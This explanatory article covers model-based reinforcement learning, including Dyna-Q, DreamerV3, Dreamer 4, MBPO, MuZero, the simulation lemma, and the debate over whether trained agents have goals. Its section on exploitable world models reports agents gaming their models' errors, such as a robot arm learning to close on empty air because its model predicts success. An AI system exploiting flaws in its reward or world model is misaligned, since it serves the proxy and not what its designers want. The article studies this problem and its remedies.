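# Model-based reinforcement learning agents that optimise a policy: their behaviour and their goals

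## What are a policy, a world model, a reward and a goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. Some agents learn from real experience alone. Model-based agents also learn a world model, which predicts what follows from an action, and many use its predictions to improve a policy, the rule that gives an action for each situation. Such agents have learned to play board games and video games and to control robots.

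We can describe such an agent by rule, listing what it does in each situation. We can also describe it by goal, naming an outcome it brings about, such as winning a game, and working out its actions from that outcome. Both descriptions may fit equally well while the agent stays in familiar situations, but they can lead to different predictions once something changes. This is why people who study AI safety argue about which description is right, and about whether a trained agent has a goal at all.

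### One small maze

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, uses a maze with three junctions, here called J1, J2 and J3. A rat starts at J1, where a left turn leads to J2 and a right turn leads to J3. A second turn takes the rat to one of four boxes and ends the run. At J2, the left box is empty and the right box holds a reward of 4. At J3, the left box holds a reward of 2 and the right box holds a reward of 3.

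The general scheme is a loop. At each time step *t* the agent receives the state of its environment, *S<sub>t</sub>*, and picks an action, *A<sub>t</sub>*. The environment responds with a reward, *R<sub>t+1</sub>*, and a new state, *S<sub>t+1</sub>*. In the maze the junctions and boxes are the states, the turns are the actions, and the reward is zero until the rat reaches a box. What the agent learns to make large is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

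$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 4 that arrives on the second step adds 3.6 to the return. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The maze example uses no discounting (γ = 1), which is harmless because every run ends. In a task that never ends, the undiscounted sum could grow without limit.

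A policy, written π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. Three entries are enough for the maze, and the best policy is left at J1, right at J2 and right at J3. In larger problems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical weights. A value function estimates the return to expect from a state under a given policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

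A junction's value depends on the rat's policy. Under the best policy, J2 is worth 4 and J3 is worth 3. If the rat tosses a coin at every junction, J2 is worth 2 and J3 is worth 2.5, so a rat that will choose at random later should turn right at the start.

### Learning with and without a world model

A model-free agent learns from real experience alone. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return to expect after action *a* in state *s*, and corrects it after every step:

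$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next state, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose all estimates start at zero, α is 0.5, γ is 1, and the rat turns left at J1 and then right at J2. The reward of 4 raises the estimate for a right turn at J2 from 0 to 2. The estimate for a left turn at J1 stays at zero on that run, because the rat passed J1 before it had found any reward. It rises to 1 on the second run with the same turns.

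A model-based agent stores where each turn leads and what each box holds. The part that predicts rewards is the reward model. With both parts, the agent can generate an imagined rollout, a sequence of states, actions and rewards that comes from the world model instead of the environment. Sutton and Barto define planning as any computation that uses a model to produce or improve a policy.

In decision-time planning, the agent plans when it has to act. At J1 it compares the four possible runs in its model, finds that left and then right yields 4, and turns left. It then usually discards the computation and plans again at J2. In background planning, the agent uses the model beforehand to improve its policy or value function for many states, and at the junction it only looks up the result. A chess program that has minutes for a move can plan at decision time, whereas an agent that must react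 at once does better with a policy prepared in advance.

A larger maze from the same book, with 47 states, shows how much background planning can reduce the number of runs an agent needs. The algorithm, Dyna-Q, records every real step in a table, which serves as its world model. After each real step, it applies the Q-learning update *n* more times, to transitions drawn at random from the table. The agent needed about 25 runs to get close to the shortest path with *n* = 0, about five with *n* = 5, and three with *n* = 50.

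Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe both decision-time and background planning as taking a model and a policy and returning a policy that is better according to the model. That policy may not be better in the environment if the model is wrong. In another of the textbook's mazes, a shorter path opened after 3,000 steps, but the Dyna-Q agent never switched to it. Its model didn't contain the path, and more planning made the agent less likely to find the opening by chance. Where responses must be fast, Alver and Precup found that background planning did better among the classical versions, while decision-time planning did as well or better among the modern ones.

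An agent that optimises a policy with a world model uses the model in training but may act without one, because a policy trained on imagined rollouts can run on its own. Some agents also search the model when they choose actions and train the policy on the search results, so there is no sharp line between using a model for training and using it to act.

### Why a reward is not yet a goal

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto adopt the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. This is a good way for a designer to pose a problem, but what the trained agent pursues, if anything, is a separate question.

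A reward can differ from what its designer wants. Suppose a robot earns +1 for escaping from a maze and zero otherwise, without discounting. Escaping in ten steps and escaping in a thousand both give a return of 1, so the robot has no incentive to hurry, even if its designer wants it to. A reward of −1 for every step would favour faster escapes. Sutton and Barto also warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

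Even a reward that is exactly right affects the agent only through training. In Q-learning, the reward is one term inside the bracket of the update formula, and the whole bracket directs the update. Sutton and Barto therefore distinguish the reward signal from this *reinforcement signal*. When training ends, the updates stop, and a typical policy network then chooses an action from the state without receiving the reward as an input.

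A goal in this sense is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that an observer attributes to a trained agent and whose pursuit explains the agent's actions. It may coincide with the reward, but an observer cannot tell from the reward function alone whether it does. For example, a rat that has learned to turn left and then right in a maze may be pursuing the largest reward, the box in that corner, or the smell of the box's contents. It may also be pursuing nothing and just making two turns. All of these produce the same behaviour in the maze where the rat learned, so an observer could distinguish them only by changing something, such as moving the contents to another box.

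### Habits and goal-directed behaviour

*Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference* (Solway and Botvinick, 2012) traces this problem to an old dispute in psychology. Clark Hull and others held that situations trigger responses directly, through associations that past reward has shaped. Edward Tolman and others held that animals anticipate the outcomes of their actions and compare them. Psychologists later came to agree that animals do both. A habit is a pattern of behaviour that a stimulus triggers more or less automatically, whereas goal-directed behaviour depends on its expected consequences. Solway and Botvinick point out that goal-directed behaviour requires knowing which outcome follows from which action and how much each outcome is worth. These are the two parts of a world model, so they treat goal-directed choice as a form of model-based reinforcement learning.

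The three-junction maze shows the difference. Suppose a rat knows the maze well, and an experimenter puts it straight into the right-hand box at J2, where it now finds a reward of 1 instead of 4. A goal-directed rat corrects its reward model. On the next run it turns right at J1 and right again at J3, and collects 3, even though it hasn't walked from the start to the devalued box since the reward changed. A rat that relies on stored action values goes left and then right as before. It has to make that trip, possibly many times, before its estimates at J2 and then at J1 fall far enough to change its route. Experimenters use this kind of change in reward to test animals for habits and agents for goals.

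Changing a maze's layout can also help show whether an animal is using a map or a simple habit. In a maze that Tolman and Honzik built in 1930, rats could take a short, medium or long path to the end. When a barrier blocked only the short path, they tended to take the medium one. When the barrier was further along and blocked both the short and medium paths, they took the long one. A map of the maze would produce this pattern, but a simple habit of taking the next-best path would not.

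An agent that plans only in the background can look habitual or goal-directed, depending on whether it has had the chance to plan between the change and the test. Its world model contains the knowledge that goal-directed choice requires, but its actions come from a finished policy. Without new planning, it will turn left in the changed maze, like the rat with the habit. If it first corrects its reward model and then trains its policy on new imagined rollouts, it can learn to turn right without another real run.

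### Two players of noughts and crosses

The rats differ in mechanism, and a well-chosen test brings the difference out. In ordinary conditions it may be invisible. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay on AI risk, imagines two programs that play noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and runs minimax: it works through the possible continuations, assumes that the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for it, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up the position in a table that gives a move for each. Both play exactly the same moves. (Sutton and Barto would call either of them a policy, since their use of the word covers a table and a search alike.)

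If we reverse the rules so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly, but the table player loses to almost anyone. Shah concludes that ascribing a goal to an agent means predicting what it will do in new circumstances, and that an agent is goal-directed if we can make that prediction by working out which behaviour best achieves the goal.

The minimax player in this example adapts because it takes the rules as an input. If the old rules were built in, it would keep trying for three in a row and make the same losing moves as the table. Search alone therefore does not make a player flexible. The description of what counts as winning also has to change, and in a learned agent that description is in the reward model, if it is anywhere.

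A reader of Shah's essay objected that someone must have filled in the table with winning in mind, so a goal was involved. One reply agreed but added that the goal need not be inside the player. The essay *three levels of motivation* goes further, claiming that a player with hard-coded responses is still best described as optimising for success at the game if it plays well enough. That description seems fair for the ordinary game, but it gives the wrong prediction for the reversed one.

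Shah admits that his criterion has a gap. One could always say that the table player has the goal of following its table, and then every agent has a goal. He wants to exclude such "goals" as weird and complicated but does not know a principled way to do it. Complexity is also a less clear guide than it looks, because the table for a small game can be short. Lomont (2024) found in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* that a table with 22 entries is enough never to lose at noughts and crosses.

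### Does goal-directed mean model-based?

Adam Shimi (2020), in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, suggested that the textbook and Shah's essay describe the same distinction. The minimax player plans with a model of the game, like the goal-directed rat. The table player resembles the rat with stored values, at least if it learned its table from play. Shimi saw that the match was imperfect. Shah's other examples of agents without goals include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". These are not habits in the psychologists' sense, since a habit has adapted to the environment in which it formed.

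Shah replied that model-based agents are typically goal-directed, because they usually search a world model for a course of action with high reward. But he thought that strong model-free agents usually are too. His examples were OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, and the board-game program AlphaZero with its search switched off. AlphaZero is a less clear example of a model-free agent than the other two, because its network was trained on the results of searches that used a model. Shah added that model-based and model-free methods often reach similar performance, although model-free methods tend to need more experience.

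Shah also gave a simpler example, an agent that gets out of mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall, which always works if the walls are all connected. He could find no model in this agent, yet it seemed somewhat goal-directed to him. Shimi replied that this depends on where the rule came from, since an agent that had *learned* the rule would presumably have inferred it from a model of what mazes are like. Shah had meant a hard-coded agent, and he kept his view. He thinks goal-directedness is a matter of degree, and he agreed that a model-based agent would be less goal-directed if it failed to update its model after a change.

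The equation therefore fails as a definition under Shah's criterion, because the criterion concerns predictions, not machinery. The criterion leaves open how good the predictions are, and OpenAI Five is a weaker example than Shah's reply suggests. He had observed in a 2018 essay that anyone who knows it trained by playing against itself can guess which behaviours it has never encountered, such as standing still to turn invisible, and expect it to cope badly with them. "It is trying to win" predicts most of its play, but a description of how it learned is a better predictor of how it handles these unfamiliar behaviours.

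## How does an agent train its policy on imagined experience?

An agent that trains on imagined rollouts repeats four steps. It acts in the environment and stores its observations, actions and rewards. It then fits its world model to the stored experience. Next it generates imagined rollouts, in which the policy picks the actions and the world model predicts the next states and rewards. Finally, it updates the policy so that actions with high imagined returns become more likely. When the agent acts again, the new policy may take it to states that the old policy never reached, giving the world model new data to learn from.

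The policy update uses rewards predicted by the reward model rather than the environment's reward directly, so a mistake in the reward model changes what the policy learns to do. There is therefore a gap between the predicted reward and the real one, in addition to the gap between reward and goal.

### From Dyna to neural world models

Richard Sutton introduced the loop in 1990 under the name Dyna. Dyna-Q, the textbook's maze agent, can only replay transitions already in its table. Later agents replace the table with a neural network, which also predicts the outcomes of actions the agent has never tried in a given state.

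David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a policy on imagined experience in *World Models* (2018). The survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* credits them with showing that an agent can learn entirely inside a "dream" environment and then use its policy outside it. A year later, Kaiser and colleagues presented SimPLe, which trained its policy inside a network that predicted the next frames on the screen. SimPLe learned Atari video games from about two hours of real play per game.

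Also in 2019, Janner and colleagues presented model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) describes MBPO as taking short imagined rollouts from an ensemble, a group of models that all learn to predict the same environment. Each rollout starts from a state that the agent really visited.

### Dreamer's world model

The best-known agents of this kind belong to the Dreamer line. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which has a world model, a policy (the "actor") and a value function (the "critic"). All three learn at the same time while the agent acts.

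DreamerV3 doesn't imagine in pixels. Its world model compresses each observation *x<sub>t</sub>* into a short code *z<sub>t</sub>* and keeps a running memory *h<sub>t</sub>* of what came before. The code and the memory together form the latent state, which stands in for the state of the environment. Three parts of the network produce it:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

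The first part of the world model updates the memory from the previous memory, code and action. The second, the encoder *q*, samples a code from the memory and the new observation. The third, the dynamics predictor *p*, predicts the code from the memory alone. An imagined rollout has no new observations, so the predicted code replaces the encoder's code and the rollout continues from there. Other parts predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the original observation from the latent state.

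Three losses, which training makes small, shape the world model. The prediction loss is high when the observation *x<sub>t</sub>*, the reward *r<sub>t</sub>* or the continuation flag *c<sub>t</sub>* was improbable according to the model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid z_t, h_t)$$

The other two losses compare the encoder with the dynamics predictor. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical:

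$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max(1, \text{KL}[\text{sg}(q) \,\|\, p]) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max(1, \text{KL}[q \,\|\, \text{sg}(p)])$$

The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", marks the distribution that the loss does not change. The dynamics loss therefore trains the predictor to match the encoder's codes, and the representation loss trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. The representation loss has a weight of only 0.1, against 1 for the other losses, because codes that carry no information are the easiest to predict. The max(1, …) also helps prevent such codes by switching both losses off once the divergence falls below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits.

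The reward model must handle rewards of very different sizes, since one game may give a reward of 1 for a success and another 1,000. It therefore assigns probabilities to a row of bins whose spacing grows exponentially, and the predicted reward is the average of the bin values, weighted by those probabilities. Hafner and colleagues set the model's output weights to zero at the start of training because they had noticed that a randomly initialised reward model could predict large rewards that delayed learning.

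An experiment on 14 tasks tested which training signals DreamerV3's latent state depends on. One version of the agent blocked the gradients from reward and value prediction from shaping the latent state, and another blocked the gradients from reconstructing the observations. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients. The latent state is therefore largely a summary of what the agent sees, whether or not it is relevant to the reward, and the agent's preferences for some outcomes over others come from the reward model, the value function and the policy.

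### From imagined returns to a better policy

DreamerV3 starts its imagined rollouts from latent states of replayed experience and continues them for 16 steps. Its discount factor is 0.997, so rewards hundreds of steps away still matter. If the reward were the same at every step forever, about 95% of the return would come from after the rollout ends (0.997<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.95). The value function has to estimate the return from these later steps.

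The training target combines imagined rewards with value estimates and is known as the λ-return. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, with Dreamer's continuation flag added, it is

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t \left[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\right]$$

where *v<sub>t+1</sub>* is the estimated value of the next state. (The formula in the DreamerV3 paper has *v<sub>t</sub>* in this place.) At λ = 0 the target looks one step ahead and relies on the value function for the rest. At λ = 1 it uses every imagined reward and needs the value function only at the end of the rollout.

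Take an imagined rollout of three steps with predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 1, in which the episode continues throughout. The value function puts the second state at 0.5, the third at 0.8 and the state after the last step at 2. With γ = 0.997 and λ = 0.95, we work backwards from the end:

- Third step: 1 + 0.997 × 2 = 2.994
- Second step: 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 2.994) ≈ 2.876
- First step: 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 2.876) ≈ 2.749

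Suppose the value function had estimated the first state's value at 0.4. The imagined return is 2.35 higher than this estimate, so training raises the estimate and makes the first action more likely. The agent may never have taken these three steps in reality. The calculation would be the same even if the reward model had predicted the final reward of 1 by mistake.

The loss for the policy π is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \left[\text{sg}\!\left(\frac{R^\lambda_t - v_t}{\max(1, S)}\right)\ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\,\text{H}[\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)]\right]$$

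Here θ stands for the weights of the policy network and *S* for the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. Dividing by *S* keeps large returns from dominating. The last term, with a small weight η, rewards the policy for staying somewhat random (H is its entropy), so it keeps exploring.

DreamerV3 acts by sampling an action from its policy without looking ahead, which makes it a background planner. When the agent acts, the policy still needs the world model's encoder and memory, which produce the latent state it takes as input, but it doesn't need the reward model.

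### What DreamerV3 learned, and from how much data

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks without adjusting its settings for any of them. The table lists six of their eight groups of tasks, with the amount of experience and the main rival agents for each.

| Tasks | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | 200 million frames | better than MuZero, Rainbow and IQN |
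| 16 ProcGen games with randomised levels | 50 million frames | better than PPG and Rainbow |
| 30 DMLab tasks in three-dimensional spaces | 100 million frames | better than IMPALA and R2D2+ with ten times the data |
| 26 Atari games, low-data version | 400,000 frames, or two hours of play | better than SimPLe, behind EfficientZero |
| 20 simulated robot tasks, from body sensors | 1 million steps | level with DMPO and TD-MPC2 |
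| 20 simulated robot tasks, from images | 1 million steps | better than DrQ-v2 and TD-MPC2 |

The DMLab comparison slightly favours DreamerV3 because, as Hafner and colleagues note, the other two agents were not designed to be data-efficient. EfficientZero, the only agent that outperformed DreamerV3, combines a learned model with search when choosing an action.

DreamerV3 also learned, without human examples, to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which requires obtaining a sequence of 12 items, starting from raw materials. It found diamonds within 100 million steps in all ten training runs, while none of the rival agents that Hafner and colleagues ran found any. The task was easier than the ordinary game because the agent could craft an item with a single action and blocks broke faster.

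### Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training. It had to use the mouse and keyboard as a human player does, and a human needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 of these actions to reach a diamond.

Training had three phases. In the first, a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) learned to predict the video from past frames and actions. In the second, the network also learned to copy the human players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item. In the third, the policy improved on imagined rollouts while the world model and reward model stayed fixed. A penalty kept the policy close to the human-like policy learned in the second phase.

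Two of the design choices keep the imagined world realistic. The network receives the current task as an input, but the part that predicts the video has no access to it. Otherwise, it might predict different events for the same action depending on what the agent was supposed to achieve. The recordings for the second phase contained extra examples of success to help train the policy and the reward model. Hafner and colleagues left these out when they trained the video predictions, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations".

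Over 1,000 one-hour test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. A policy built on the vision-language model Gemma 3, which learned only by copying the same recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Imagined practice helped most with the hardest items and also made the agent faster. DreamerV3 had simpler controls and could practise in the game, so the 0.7% does not mean that Dreamer 4 is a weaker agent.

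During the tests, the agent pursued tasks in a fixed order that people had written in advance, ending with the diamond. The policy supplied the behaviour for each task but not the order, so "Dreamer 4 wants a diamond" would be a misleading summary of these games.

### Robots and video models

Dreamer 4 is still the newest version on Hafner's website, and others have applied the method to robots. In *PWM* (2025), Georgiev and colleagues first train a world model on recorded data for many tasks. They then differentiate through this model to calculate how a small change in each action would change the imagined return, and adjust the policy to increase that return. DreamerV3 instead updates its policy based only on which actions turned out better than expected. PWM's method needs a smooth model, and Georgiev and colleagues argue that a learned model can be smoother than real physics, where forces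 jump when objects touch.

*WMPO* (Zhu et al., 2025) trains robot policies inside a video model that predicts whole images. The policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models start from networks trained on ordinary images, so imagined images suit them better than Dreamer's latent codes would. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a variation on Dreamer, combines its world model with a differentiable physics simulator to fly small drones.

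### What a model adds to stored experience

An old objection to training on imagined experience is that an agent could instead store its real transitions and train on them repeatedly, a method known as experience replay. The stored transitions contain no errors, and a world model learns from the same data, so it isn't obvious what the model adds. It can predict the outcomes of untried actions, but a value function can also generalise to those actions.

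Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of using data to narrow down the optimal action values in a deterministic environment with known rewards. The agent starts with a set of candidate environments, one of which is real, each with its own optimal action values. It can discard every environment that contradicts an observed transition and keep the action values of the rest. Or it can ignore the environments and discard only the action values that are inconsistent with the observed transitions, which is close to what Q-learning does. They prove that the first method never leaves more candidate sets of action values than the second and sometimes leaves fewer.

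For example, the second way loses information in a building with two levers in every room. In one candidate environment, lever A always opens the left door and lever B the right door, and in the other it is the reverse. The agent pulls A in a room where both doors lead to equally good places, and the left door opens. This shows what the levers do in every other room. But an agent that only checks action values learns nothing, because pulling A in this room has the same value in both environments.

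The advantage disappears if the candidates include every possible table of transitions, because the agent then can't use what happens in one room to predict what happens in another. The table in Dyna-Q is a model of this kind. Replay could also have produced Dyna-Q's gain over plain Q-learning in the textbook's maze.

Young and colleagues then tested whether ordinary neural networks show the same advantage in three-by-three mazes with the exit in a corner. All agents trained on every possible step in mazes with one wall. They also saw varying amounts of data from the test mazes, which had two walls. One agent used replay, one used one-step imagined rollouts, and one used ten-step imagined rollouts.

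When the data included every step from the test mazes, all three agents learned the right actions. When it included only the steps along the path to the exit, both agents with a model succeeded, but the replay agent failed. The data had no examples of the other actions failing in these mazes, and some of those actions had been better in the one-wall mazes. When the data covered only the cell furthest from the exit, only the agent with ten-step rollouts found the way to the exit, because its rollouts could reach the other cells. When there was no data from the test mazes, all three agents failed. The rollouts always began in recorded states, so none entered a two-wall maze.

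In larger environments, the learned model's advantage over replay depended on whether there was a regularity for it to learn. In one game, the agent had to walk around a grid and switch on buttons. With many buttons, a simple learned model did much better than replay. In an open grid with nothing to generalise from, the model did worse than replay as the grid grew, because it could at best memorise what the replay agent had stored exactly.

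A third game had several pipes, and the agent received a reward only when signals reached the ends of all of them at once. With nine pipes, random actions have about one chance in 387 million of producing the right sequence. Some learned models led to better policies in this game than a perfect model did. Young and colleagues found that these reward models wrongly predicted some reward when only some of the pipe ends were active, and this error happened to give the policy a gradual path to the full reward.

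### How small errors add up

In an imagined rollout, each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors can compound. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives an example from a text game in which the policy tried to dance in a closet. The world model predicted a response in which dancing was impossible there but the score rose by ten points. The policy took this as evidence that amusing actions earn points, and tried singing next.

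The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits how much such errors can matter. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, states it for a model with correct rewards:

$$\left|J_{M^*}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)\right| \le \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|P(\cdot \mid s,a) - P^*(\cdot \mid s,a)\big\|_1\Big]$$

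The left side is the difference between the policy's expected return in the real environment, *M*\*, and in the model, *M*. On the right, *V*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible return, and the last factor is the model's average one-step error. To calculate this error, we add up the differences between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to each next state after a given state and action, then average over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the real environment.

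Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 at every step and never falls in reality, but in its model it falls with probability 0.001 per step and then earns nothing more. The one-step error is 0.002, because the model's probability of falling is 0.001 too high and its probability of staying upright is 0.001 too low. With γ = 0.99, the real return is 100 and the return in the model is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91. The lemma allows a difference of up to 20. With γ = 0.997, the real return is 333, the return in the model is 250, and the lemma allows a difference of up to 222. The same one-step error therefore makes the return in the model 9% too low over the shorter horizon and 25% too low over the longer one.

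Relative to the highest possible return, the limit grows in proportion to the horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Jiang points out that almost no method that learns from single transitions can do better, and that many model-free methods do worse. World models' bad reputation for compounding errors must then have another cause. He attributes it to practitioners often training models to predict one next state and measuring the error as a distance, for instance between two images. An image can be close to the right one by this measure and still show a situation that could never occur. The lemma requires the right *probabilities*, which a small distance guarantees only under further conditions. A small distance is still good enough if similar states always have similar values, as in many simple control problems.

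Timor and colleagues extend the lemma to a learned reward model. Their version assumes a deterministic environment. An error of at most ε in each predicted reward changes the return by at most ε/(1 − γ). Errors in the predicted states add a separate term, which grows when small differences in state lead to large differences in later states, rewards or actions. The limit held in all 525 simulated cases they checked, but it was typically about 65 times the actual difference, so it is a poor guide to how wrong a particular model is.

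Random reward errors that average out to zero make learning noisier, but the agent can reduce this noise by generating more rollouts. More rollouts don't remove a systematic reward error, which moves the policy in the wrong direction every time.

### How a policy comes to exploit the errors

The simulation lemma applies to one given policy, but training compares many policies and keeps those that do well in the model. Some of these do well there because the model is wrong.

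Suppose the agent's model of the textbook's three-junction maze swaps the two turns at J1 but is otherwise correct. In the model, a right turn at J1 leads to J2 and from there to the reward of 4, so the agent learns to turn right at J1. In the real maze, this takes it to J3, where it turns right again and collects 3. The policy that turns left at J1 would have earned 4 in the real maze, but the model predicts a reward of 3 for it.

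*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this reversal into a definition. A model *T*′ of an environment *T* is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two rank in opposite order:

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

If the agent may choose among all policies, including those that change over time, any model that ranks policies differently from the environment is exploitable, unless all policies are equally good under one of the two. Choosing among a finite number of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. These results show that a misleading pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. The same paper uses the simulation lemma to derive a horizon within which an agent can avoid a relaxed version of the problem.

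In practice, training does find such policies. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had to dodge fireballs in a video game, and in its imagined version of the game it found a way of moving that kept the monsters from ever shooting. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube. Its world model predicted that the cube would "magically" attach to the arm after some grasps that missed it, and the agent learned to make those grasps. Because they do lift the cube in the model, we can still describe the agent's behaviour there as trying to pick up the cube, even though someone who watched the arm close on empty air might doubt that description.

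The usual remedy for the arm's problem is to return to the first step of the loop and collect more real experience. The researchers let the agent act, added its failures to the training data, and retrained both the model and the planner. Success on the harder tasks rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model, and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another, which went through two such rounds. This works well when the model makes a bad action look good, because the agent tries the action and sees it fail. It doesn't help when the model makes a good action look bad, as happened with the Dyna-Q agent that never found the new shortcut.

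MBPO's short rollouts are less likely to contain model errors. If a model goes wrong with a probability of 0.001 per step, about 28% of 333-step rollouts contain an error, but fewer than 2% of 16-step rollouts do. However, short rollouts explore less, as the single-step agent in the small mazes showed. They also make the agent depend more on its value function, which in Dreamer has itself learned largely from imagined returns. An ensemble also helps, because an agent that switches between several models can't rely on errors peculiar to one.

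Dreamer 4 can't collect new data, so it makes sense to keep its policy close to human behaviour, where the world model has seen many examples. But the policy may then miss good strategies that no human player used. *HaWMPO* (2026) constrains the robot's policy less and adds a second model that estimates how reliable each imagined rollout is. Rollouts that look like hallucinations then count for less in the policy update. However, the policy can also exploit errors in the second model by learning to produce unreliable rollouts that this model rates as reliable.

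## How does searching a learned model improve a policy?

DreamerV3 trains on imagined rollouts but doesn't look ahead when it acts. DeepMind's AlphaZero and MuZero search through possible continuations before every move, then train the policy to choose the moves that the search favoured. The improved policy guides the next search, which can find still better moves.

### AlphaZero searches with the rules

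AlphaZero plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and let it learn everything else by playing against itself. Because it has the rules, its model of the game is perfect. What it learns is a neural network that takes a position *s* and produces a policy and a value:

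$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The policy **p** gives a probability for each move, and *v* estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The network narrows the search to promising moves. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, examined 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. Stockfish uses an elaborate form of minimax, the method of the noughts-and-crosses player. AlphaZero instead averages the values of the positions it has examined after a move. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better because the network's errors tend to cancel out, whereas minimax passes the largest errors up to the current move.

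### MuZero learns the model it searches

MuZero does without the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with a learned model made of three functions:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1, \dots, o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The representation function *h* turns the observations so far into a hidden state. The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function *f* takes a hidden state and, like AlphaZero's network, predicts a policy and a value. A superscript gives the number of imagined steps, so *s*² is the hidden state after two imagined actions.

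MuZero receives the list of legal moves for the current position but not for the positions it imagines during search. Illegal moves never occur in its training games, so the network soon learns not to predict them. An imagined game can also continue past checkmate, and training teaches the network to keep predicting the same value after that point.

### One decision, step by step

The search builds a tree with the current hidden state at its root and a branch for each action. It runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, and each simulation has three stages.

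The first stage is selection. Starting from the root, the search repeatedly follows the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average return that the search has found after this action, *P* is the probability that the policy gives it, and *N* is the number of visits so far. The factor *c* starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly with the number of visits. An action scores well if it has led to good results, or if the policy gives it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it.

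Expansion begins when the path reaches an action that the search hasn't tried from that state. The dynamics function predicts the action's reward and the next hidden state, and the prediction function supplies a policy and a value for the new state. The simulation stops there rather than playing to the end of the game, because the value estimates the return from the remaining moves.

In the backup stage, the search passes the result back along the path. If an action led to imagined rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> and then to a state with value *v*, its return in this simulation is *r*<sub>1</sub> + γ*r*<sub>2</sub> + γ²*v*. The search includes this return in the action's average *Q* and adds one to the action's visit count.

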